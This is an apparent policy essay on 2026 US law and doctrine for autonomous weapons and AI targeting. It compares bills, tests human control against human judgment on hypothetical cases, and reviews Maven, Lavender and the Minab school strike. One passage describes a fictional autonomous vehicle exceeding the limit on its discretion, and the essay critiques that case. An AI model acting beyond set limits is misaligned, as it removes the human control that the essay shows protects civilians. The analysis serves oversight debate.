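Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to change the contract to remove these safeguards, and Anthropic refused. In February and March the Pentagon took measures against Anthropic that Liang calls coercive and unprecedented.

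The Pentagon has a serious argument. Elected governments, not their suppliers, should arguably decide which lawful weapons an army uses, and a commander would not want to find out during a battle that a contract forbids something. A supplier can answer that it knows its own model's weaknesses and should not have to sell the model for a task it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could also have pointed to the Directive as a sufficient safeguard, whatever the contract allowed. That argument is less reassuring because the president ordered a revision of the Directive about three months later.

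Citing internal documents seen by Bloomberg, Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that in April the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The doctrine is separate from Directive 3000.09 and could change how staff choose targets without any change to the directive's rules on weapons.

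### The order to rewrite the Directive

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on AI in the national security agencies. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that, "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". According to DefenseScoop, the memorandum also directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

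Annual review is easy to defend, since the previous revision came more than ten years after the first version and AI has changed enormously since 2023. The 90-day deadline is harder to defend. It may allow enough time to clarify definitions, which is roughly what a Just Security contributor wanted when asking the Pentagon to explain how the Directive applies to "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps. But it leaves very little time to find out whether a shorter test programme would let through weapons that misidentify their targets.

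Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, raised this concern in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked what would protect people if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He asked for answers by 26 June.

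Most of Gallego's argument is about military risk. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations. He asked whether adversaries might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, had staff assigned to reducing civilian harm.

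The manipulation scenario is speculative, and Gallego asked whether the department had assessed it, without claiming that it was happening. But it shows that careful review can serve military aims as well as humanitarian ones, since an army gains little from fielding a weapon a few months sooner if the weapon's mistake causes it to lose its bases.

### What the Senate committee would require

Congress was meanwhile working on the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. As Liang describes it, the draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then lists what weapons and AI systems must do:

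- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end the use of force;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give the people in control adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement, treaties and department policy.

The United States chose the word "judgment" partly to avoid implying manual control, yet three of the six items are about supervision, intervention and manual control. The committee apparently found it easier to specify what people should be able to do to a weapon than how good their judgment should be. The records are a useful addition because they let an investigator check afterwards what an operator knew and how the weapon selected its target.

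Much of the draft follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would make it policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The Directive's key sentence requires a design that allows judgment, but the bill would require the secretary to ensure that personnel exercise it and "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. This shift from regulating design to regulating conduct is probably the most important change of wording in the bill.

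Weapons meant to work without a radio link would be difficult to monitor, so Coons and Reed included an exception for them. The secretary could use a weapon without continuous monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable for the task than reviewed alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The exception reflects the American argument that less human control sometimes gives better results, but it requires the Pentagon to make that case for each weapon. The committee veto may be legally weak, since the Supreme Court struck down a veto by a single chamber of Congress in 1983.

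A separate clause of the Coons-Reed bill would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", with no exception for unmonitored weapons. The hardest cases, such as unmonitored weapons, therefore again depend on how the undefined word "appropriate" is interpreted.

The bill defines its levels of human judgment by how dangerous a weapon's failure would be, not by how much judgment its use requires. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The bill does not specify what more a person must know or consider before using a level 2 weapon, and both levels go through the same review. For other AI capabilities, level 2 depends on whether the software uses protected personal data or whether its failure would severely affect the mission. A program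 that recommended the wrong house might not reach level 2 if the mission could succeed anyway.

The Coons-Reed review would also involve fewer officials. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify each weapon, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy, whose approval the Directive requires at both stages, would have no formal role. The under secretary for research and engineering is also the department's chief technology officer, so the official in charge of promoting new technology would be the main judge of whether it is ready.

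### Ultimate human responsibility

The committee took the idea of ultimate human responsibility from Senator Mark Kelly, whose bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, came before the U.S. Senate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Kelly's own bill defines the phrase as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the weapon's operating environment, supervise and stop the weapon, and ensure that its use is lawful.

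The six items in the committee's list closely match Kelly's design requirements, but Kelly applies all six only "to the maximum extent practicable" and requires supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design". Some qualification is unavoidable, since nobody can take manual control by radio of a drone whose radio is jammed. But the second qualification reverses the logic of the Directive, which requires the design to leave room for the appropriate amount of judgment, by letting the design help determine how much supervision is appropriate. An engineer who leaves out the radio therefore also weakens the case for requiring someone to supervise.

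Other parts of Kelly's bill are firmer. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's testing office, would have to certify any weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision before the Pentagon could field it. Before certification, an independent team would have to attack the weapon with jamming, spoofing and other methods. Operators would regularly have to prove that they could still identify targets by hand, and they would be able to report problems without fear of reprisal. A central register would collect reports of failures and near misses, following the model of aviation safety.

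The committee adopted the register and gave the testing office a large role, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. It also adopted a proposal by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton to study how AI affects essential fighting skills. If soldiers stop practising how to recognise targets, they will be worse at noticing when a machine misidentifies one.

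The committee would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out a proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Wilbanks and Chappell conclude that the steps in Congress leave important gaps in civilian protection.

### The House bills

The House committee's version of the defence bill, approved on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the Directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the content to the department.

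On 17 July three House members from both parties proposed a stricter rule. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), exempts defences against missiles and other munitions, and adds to the Directive without replacing it.

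The word "or" weakens the first requirement. If oversight is enough, nobody has to approve a target, and a supervisor watching dozens of drones might satisfy the rule. The requirement to check targets is more demanding because someone must find evidence, not just be present. Unlike the Directive, it also covers targets that a decision-support system proposes for an AI-enabled weapon.

| Text | Main requirement | Main exception or qualification |
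|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The design must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment | The deputy secretary may waive the senior review for urgent military need |
| Coons-Reed bill | Personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and monitor deployed weapons that use AI | The secretary may allow an unmonitored weapon that proves safer, unless a committee objects |
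| Kelly bill | Commanders and operators must be able to understand, supervise and stop the weapon | Supervision and intervention apply "when appropriate given system design" |
| House bill of July | Lethal use needs oversight, approval or a person in the loop, and people must check AI-generated targets | Missile defence is exempt |

### Where the texts stand in December 2026

NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for the new Directive passed on 3 September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it. The law would still require it to tell the defence committees within 30 days, but the committees would not have to tell anyone else.

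The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put robust limits in the final act. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on, which both chambers must still pass and the president must sign.

The negotiated text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its parts on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. Neither part has a heading for a general rule on human judgment. The Senate committee's rule may still be in the text, because Coons and Reed wrote it as a rule on acquisition, and defence bills cover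 acquisition policy in a later part.

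## Control and judgment compared on hard cases

Several of the American bills call for human judgment but describe it as the ability to monitor, interrupt and take over a weapon. This wording is merely redundant if judgment and control mean the same thing, but if they differ, a weapon could meet one standard and fail the other.

### The argument that the phrases are equivalent

Heather Roff thinks the two phrases mean essentially the same thing. She argued this in a December 2016 paper for the Geneva talks and again in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

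She begins with who bears the legal duties. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that distinction and proportionality bind persons, because an inanimate object cannot take on an obligation. Supporters of meaningful human control agree. She argues that, for commanders, these duties match the positive and negative control that military doctrine already describes. A commander exercises both by having authority over the use of force and delegating parts of the work. Under either "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment", an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if somebody with the right authority delegated the task properly.

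Roff argues that "control" doesn't add a physical requirement, because nobody has ever physically controlled a weapon after releasing it, whether it was a sling stone, an arrow or a nuclear missile. She imagines a combat aircraft that flies to set coordinates, assesses threats, picks a missile, fires it and flies home. Such an aircraft might satisfy both "human control" and "appropriate human judgment". In 2018, Human Rights Watch also treated "control", "judgment" and "intervention" as different names that states used for one concept.

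If Roff is right, the American phrase requires more than the US government intends. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) summarises her December paper. If the law requires people to make the judgments, armed forces must limit their use of autonomous weapons so that commanders can still make them. Weapons that learn would be unacceptable, because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. By contrast, Directive 3000.09 requires only new tests when learning changes how a weapon operates. Two people could therefore agree that the phrases are equivalent and still disagree about which weapons meet the standard.

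### Judgment before launch and control after it

American officials reject the idea that control and judgment are equivalent. In 2025 they opposed combining the two "in a single package" because a merged standard would leave more room for different interpretations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In March 2026 they refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

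Some of this may be bargaining, but one important difference between the words is that a person can exercise judgment once and be finished. An article in War on the Rocks argues for "judgment" because it describes the accountable role of people who authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. It also argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack.

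Control usually implies that someone can still change what happens. Both the ICRC and Roff and Moyes count the chance to intervene in time as part of control. Judgment does not require that chance, since a commander can make a sound decision and be unable to change the outcome an hour later.

But the contrast between control and judgment cannot be absolute. An essay from the Hoover Institution points out that a knife stays fully under its user's control, while nobody controls a bullet after it is fired. If control had to last until the moment of harm, soldiers could use knives but not rifles. Every workable standard therefore allows some gap between the last chance to intervene and the strike. The useful disagreement is about how long that gap may be and how much the situation may change during it.

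### Five cases

The table applies three standards: control over each attack, which Article 36 and the ICRC call for; control understood as broad functions of command; and appropriate judgment, the American standard. Each verdict reflects how supporters usually explain the standard, though no supporter has ruled on all five cases.

| Case | Control over each attack | Control as broad functions | Appropriate judgment |
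|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic missile defence | Passes if the crew can switch it off | Passes if friendly aircraft have safe routes | Passes if the crew understands the automatic mode |
| A guided bomb dropped through cloud | Passes if the information is recent | Passes if staff keep the target under review | Passes if the crew has a sound briefing |
| A munition that searches an area for hours | Fails unless users tightly limit time, area and targets | Passes if the staff planned for the whole period | Depends on the setting, with no fixed maximum |
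| An operator who approves machine-chosen targets in seconds | Fails | Passes only if people checked the targets earlier | The operator fails, but a commander might not |
| A swarm that nobody can recall | Fails, except perhaps in a short attack on a military formation | Passes only if the plan can survive changes after launch | Can pass if the swarm stops at its set limits |

### Missile defence and the guided bomb

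A crew may have only seconds to respond to a sea-skimming missile, too little time to approve each shot. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of unsupervised weapons, objects that requiring direct control over individual attacks would forbid automatic defences against such missiles. That would be true if control meant approving every shot, but a captain who turns on the automatic mode has taken the positive action that Article 36 asks for. ARI, which wants Congress to set a minimum time for human decisions, would also exempt time-critical defences.

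The standards lead to the same verdict, but an investigator would look for different mistakes under each. In the Patriot incident of April 2003, an investigator looking for control over the attack would start with the operator. One who saw control as a set of broad functions would look at the planners, who set up no safe corridors. One who applied the American standard of appropriate human judgment would look at what the crew had learned to notice.

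Ekelhof's example of a pilot dropping a guided bomb through cloud is an easier case, because staff have already studied the target, a compound that cannot move, and the bomb falls for perhaps a minute. The verdicts become doubtful only if the strike was approved long ago and civilians may have moved in since. Roff adds that insisting on direct human control can do harm if it leads an army to choose an unguided bomb or mortar over a more accurate weapon.

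### A munition above a road

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy armour from using a country road at night. The commander launches a munition with no radio link, which will circle overhead and attack any vehicle that matches the profile of an armoured one. Two civilian vehicles an hour enter the area, and the munition has a 1 percent chance of striking each one in error.

Each civilian vehicle has a 0.99 chance of passing without being struck. The chance that *n* vehicles all pass is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The figures below assume that no enemy vehicle arrives first and uses up the munition.

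| Time over the road | Civilian vehicles | Chance of a wrongful strike |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1 | 1% |
| Two and a half hours | 5 | 5% |
| Six hours | 12 | 11% |
| Six hours, with traffic rising to 20 vehicles an hour for the last two | 48 | 38% |

The munition is equally accurate in every row, but the risk also depends on how long it flies and how busy the road is. To judge the attack, a commander therefore has to consider flight time and traffic as well as whether the munition is accurate enough.

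The commander can do this calculation before launch. If the mission justifies a risk of at most 5 percent, a timer set to two and a half hours keeps the risk within that limit without anyone watching. Repeated approval would not reduce the risk by itself. Twelve half-hour flights, each with its own order, also carry a total risk of 11 percent unless somebody learns something between flights and acts on it.

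Judgment and control differ in the last row because judgment at launch can deal with changes that people foresee, but other changes call for some continuing control. If the extra traffic consists of farmers starting work at dawn, a commander who knows the area can set the munition to stop before then. If the traffic comes from an accident that has closed another road, nobody could have known at launch, and only a person with a working link, or a rule that makes the munition leave a busy road, could keep the risk down.

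None of these percentages makes the attack unlawful by itself, since proportionality also depends on how many people are in each vehicle and how militarily important the armour is. But they make "appropriate" hard to apply without a time limit, and the Directive sets none beyond what the commander intends.

Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* quotes an account of Kargu-2 drones in Libya whose users had programmed them to attack without a data link, a capability the account calls "fire, forget and find". The account describes the drones' programming but does not prove that a drone chose a human target by itself. A data link can change the verdict. In the Lieber Institute's example, an operator on a destroyer launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel but must still authorise the engagement.

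### Approval in seconds

An operator who approves every target has more formal control than the commander above the road, but may exercise less judgment. The United States rejects reflexive button-pressing, as do Roff and Moyes, so campaigners and the US government agree about the operator. Under the American standard, though, a commander's earlier judgment might make up for the operator's reflexive approval.

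According to the Lieber Institute, Israeli operators in Gaza often spent only twenty seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a target, and the system reportedly had a 10 percent error rate. At that pace, one operator would approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 would be wrong if the operator caught no errors.

The pilot above the clouds also pressed a button on cue, but analysts, lawyers and a commander had examined the compound beforehand. If a program nominates a person as a target and the operator's twenty seconds are the only human check, nobody has done that examination. The view of control as broad functions explains this difference best. It also implies that a quick final approval may be acceptable when the earlier work was sound and still current.

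ARI proposes its minimum decision time because an operator without at least a few seconds to think can end up approving recommendations without evaluating them. The minimum would prevent the fastest approvals, but the operators in Gaza already had more than a few seconds. They also needed evidence independent of the recommendation.

### A swarm that nobody can recall

Operators may be unable to reach a swarm flying under radio silence once it launches. Winter (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, asks for a solid chain of command, operators who can anticipate the effects, fixed mission parameters, a defined area and a way to deactivate the weapon. He thinks it safest to keep the weapon under an operator's direct control and open to intervention. An operator who cannot reach the swarm can neither control it nor intervene, but a timer that shuts down each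 drone might still provide a form of deactivation.

Whether a timer is enough depends partly on whether the drones' mistakes are independent or shared. Suppose the swarm spends six hours over the same road and meets the same twelve civilian vehicles. If each vehicle has an independent 1 percent chance of being hit, the swarm will wrongly strike 0.12 vehicles on average. Suppose instead there is a 1 percent chance that the drones share a software fault that makes them attack every civilian vehicle they meet. The average is still 0.12, but if the fault is present, the swarm will wrongly strike all twelve.

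A supervisor who could recall the swarm after its first mistake would reduce the average from 0.12 to only 0.11 for separate errors, but to 0.01 for the shared fault. Drones that run the same software are likely to share its faults, so recall is especially valuable for a swarm, provided the supervisor notices the mistake quickly.

Supporters of the broad view also cannot approve the swarm simply because the staff did its work before launch. In the earlier example of forty targets, a friendly battalion moved early and the staff sent an aircraft to a different target. The staff could not have redirected a swarm that was already in the air and out of contact. Deconfliction continues until the last weapon has struck, so a command that gives up the ability to recall its weapons must leave a wide margin for friendly movements.

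Under the Directive, the swarm could be acceptable if it either finishes within the time and area its commander intended or breaks off. Using it for a ten-minute attack on a tank column in empty desert seems defensible under all three standards. Using it over a town is much harder to defend, because a street can fill with people in ten minutes.

### Directives written in advance

Some authors would replace "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that people make judgments beforehand and record them in an *advance control directive*, because supervision during an operation may fail. A cyber defence may act too fast for anyone to follow, a swarm may do too many things at once, and an underwater vehicle on a long patrol may do so little that its supervisors stop paying attention. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients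 set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

To prepare a directive, a commander would work through many simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would adjust the speed of the simulations so that people could examine each decision of a fast system and stay interested in a slow one. The directive would set out the authorised missions, the conditions the system can handle, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the system must keep. Once out of contact, the system would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios and carry out only what the commander had authorised.

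Such a directive could require the munition above the road to leave if it counted more than five vehicles in an hour. This would address the closed road even if nobody had predicted the accident, and it would reduce the need for live control. But somebody must still anticipate that heavy traffic could be a danger, and the munition must count vehicles correctly.

Devitt openly acknowledges the weakness of the medical model. Extensive evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and rarely match the cases they discussed. War is hardly more predictable. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that its goals will not change. This reply supports short directives for narrow tasks more than long ones for complicated battles. Medical consent also means little if the patient lacked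 important facts, and similarly, a commander who signs a directive after a partial briefing has not really exercised judgment.

### Command by intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for something looser. They define meaningful human control as direct supervision with a capacity to intervene, and argue that this slows decisions and relies on communication links that an enemy can jam. They would instead extend mission command to machines. The commander would state the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine would work out the method. The machine could also divide the mission and delegate parts to other machines.

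A fictional rescue illustrates this. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and chooses one of three routes it proposes. If a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and include a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle is in a radio dead zone, so its message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and replies, approving the detour.

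Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and it is probably the right result for the wounded soldier. But the vehicle had already made the decision, so the commander did not control it, and the vehicle exceeded the limit on its discretion as soon as that limit became inconvenient. The military equivalent might be a munition that finds no tanks in its assigned valley, loses its link and searches the next valley because its commander wanted tanks destroyed. The Directive would require that munition to break off. Hepworth and colleagues might well agree, since they also want certified bounds on what machines do. In that case, the munition needs more than a statement of intent; it also needs some limits that it may not reinterpret.

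The rescue is also weak evidence that machines can follow intent. An earlier assessment answered "yes and no" when asked whether machines could apply a commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues changed all three answers to "yes", based partly on a story they had written themselves. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet measured, or even defined, a machine's understanding of a mission.

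### Judgment at every stage

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* combines control and judgment by treating human control as a series of judgments made throughout a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen, and poor data may lead a weapon to misidentify targets. Commanders decide where, when and against what the weapon may operate. Operators guide it, watch it and end engagements that risk breaking the law. In some ways operators have the least control, because they may be tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine.

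The Hoover Institution essay goes back further, to the political decision to develop a weapon and the earliest research, where it argues human control is greatest. It recommends copying air crash investigators, who establish whether a user or a technical fault caused the crash, then use records to trace who was responsible for the training or the faulty part.

Deveraux (2026) takes this reasoning to its limit, arguing that people are always in control of lethal autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. This is useless as a standard because it would count a commander as in control whether he sent a swarm into a crowded market or against tanks in a desert. Just Security avoids this problem by asking states to specify who makes each judgment, where and when.

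GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, notes that spreading judgment so widely brings back the problem of many hands, since no single commander can grasp the responsibilities of everyone involved. These people also contribute different things. A developer's choice may affect thousands of attacks, but the developer cannot know that a bus will turn onto the road during one of them. An operator who sees the bus and can stop the attack has a power that earlier judgment, however careful, does not provide.

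### Control without live oversight

Wood keeps the word "control" but argues that people can control a weapon that nobody is watching. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) lists three forms of control: limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and interaction with people during use. Wood in effect thinks the first two can be enough without the third.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that may mistake bulldozers or heavy farm machinery for tanks. Its user could keep it away from building sites and send it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks may be out but farmers are not. The user could also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or add a camera, though fog and smoke would limit the camera. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and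 the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and he thinks people must be in the policy loop.

Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. A soldier who wants every armoured vehicle in a grid square destroyed, understands the weapon and sends it there is extending their will. An analyst who starts from a machine's recommendation and defers to it is offloading theirs. A munition that nobody watches may therefore be under better human control than a weapon whose operator approves each target in seconds, even though weapons with a person in the loop are usually ranked as better controlled.

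The cases above partly support Wood, but the distinction depends more on how people use a system than on what kind of system it is. A commander who launches a munition on its default settings without checking the area has also offloaded judgment. Wood accepts that, with good design and training, decision-support systems can improve a person's judgment.

He also attaches strict conditions, assuming that users act in good faith, ruling out weapons that learn in the field and expecting narrow limits on time and place. He does not conclude that armed forces should use every weapon that meets these conditions. His conditions bring him closer to Article 36 and the ICRC than his complaint about "bans in disguise" suggests, since both organizations also want limits on time, area and targets. The remaining disagreement is mainly about when those limits can replace supervision.

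Wood is less clear about what counts as control. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally, but also that control requires enough competence to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well. The first claim implies that requiring meaningful control does not prevent recklessness. But if control requires foresight, a commander who cannot predict the morning traffic loses control of the munition above the road at dawn.

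## When AI plans, prioritises and recommends targets

Wood's example of an analyst who defers to a machine's recommendation is an especially hard case for the view that control consists of broad functions such as planning and prioritising, because software now does some of that work. A commander could have a person fire every weapon and still give up much of what this view counts as control.

### From sensor data to a ranked list

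A decision-support system turns a mass of sensor data into a few proposals that a person can act on. For example, a force might use one to search for mobile missile launchers.

| Step | What the software does | What a person can still question |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Draws in drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports | How old is each source, and what is missing? |
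| Detect | Marks a long vehicle under some trees as a probable launcher | Could it be a timber lorry? |
| Fuse | Links the vehicle to a radar track and to a message about fuel | Do all three concern the same vehicle? |
| Nominate | Compares the vehicle with the target and no-strike lists and puts it forward | Are the lists up to date, and would an attack be lawful? |
| Rank | Places it third out of sixty | What does the ranking reward? |
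| Match | Proposes an aircraft and a bomb | Would another weapon, or waiting, endanger fewer people? |
| Approve | Shows a summary and records the answer | Does the summary contain enough to justify a refusal? |

The officer at the last step could in principle ask every earlier question, but may see only a summary such as "launcher, third priority", which doesn't show that the identification depends on one blurred image. To challenge the identification, the officer needs the image, time to study it and preferably some evidence that the software did not use.

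Ranking can hide a judgment too. Suppose the program multiplies each target's military value by the probability that the identification is right. A fuel depot with a value of 6 and a probability of 0.9 scores 5.4. A suspected headquarters with a value of 12 and a probability of 0.5 scores 6, so it ranks above the depot even though it is as likely as not to be something else. This is a sensible way to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone, but it is dangerous for deciding where to drop a bomb unless somebody also sets a minimum probability. A commander who accepts the default settings and works down the list, instead of choosing the values and the minimum, has mostly let the software prioritise the targets.

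### Maven and the war in Iran

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. US forces have used it in targeting since at least 2019, when it contributed to the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book that Wilbanks and Chappell cite. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including the fuel and munitions required. In a video that KTVZ describes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said people had previously moved possible targets by hand through eight or nine systems.

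Maven performs only some of the functions of command. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, it was built for intelligence and targeting, and it does not deconflict airspace or direct thousands of drones in real time. It mainly affects prioritisation and the parts of planning that concern targets, which determine what a force attacks.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Wilbanks and Chappell put the number of targets selected on the first day at ten times what US forces could have processed before Maven. Albergotti notes that US Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets rather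 than fixed ones that analysts have already identified, so the figures do not mean that anyone made 1,000 fresh decisions in a day.

The role language models played is disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. Albergotti describes a narrower role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. These accounts may be partly compatible, since an analyst could read about a building in a summary and then add it to a target list. In a sworn declaration for a lawsuit, Stanley said that another model, xAI's Grok, had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. "Contributed" could mean anything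 from tidying a report to proposing the target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI helps his staff sift data in seconds but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. This would reassure anyone who thinks control lies in the decision to engage, but it leaves open who decides what commanders see first, which matters if control lies in prioritisation.

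In O'Connor's article, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. US Air Force doctrine already warns staff against attacking targets without regard to the objective. Software that makes it easier to find the next target does not correct that mistake and may make it more tempting.

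### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli military has publicly described one system, the Gospel, as a way to produce targets quickly. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported on another, Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, while the Gospel recommended buildings. The same reporting is the source of the twenty-second approvals and the 10 percent error rate that the Lieber Institute cites.

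Israel's military disputes this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The evidence therefore firmly establishes that Israel used software to help produce targets, but not how much its officers relied on it. Several officers gave similar accounts, but anonymously, and the military holds the records that could settle the question.

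According to *+972*, the army authorised broad use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of its results and found it about 90 percent accurate. If so, people exercised a kind of control long before any strike, when they learned roughly how often the system was wrong and decided to use it. The broad view can explain why that decision mattered more than any single approval, but it needs a standard from law or ethics to explain why the decision was wrong, since a command can plan and prioritise very effectively while accepting far too many mistakes.

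### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Other counts run as high as 175.

The site had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security reports that satellite images show it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, with bright paint and playgrounds added, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. A preliminary American inquiry found that officers at Central Command had used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism.

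Several people had a chance to catch the error. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information. The Pentagon's target-development software also contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency". Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did.

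Investigators considered early on whether AI was to blame. Officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was human error, whatever the inquiry concluded about the technology, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. But in September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline goes further than this, because overreliance on software is a human error and nothing in the finding shows that a program chose the school.

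The public has had to rely on anonymous officials for much of this account. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the review had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to the secretary of defense wanted it withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

American forces have made similar mistakes without AI. Lawfare compares Minab with the attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and a strike in Afghanistan in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Minab may differ in the pace of targeting. A staff that handles ten times as many targets has less time to question why one of the records is so old, and each warning slows its work further.

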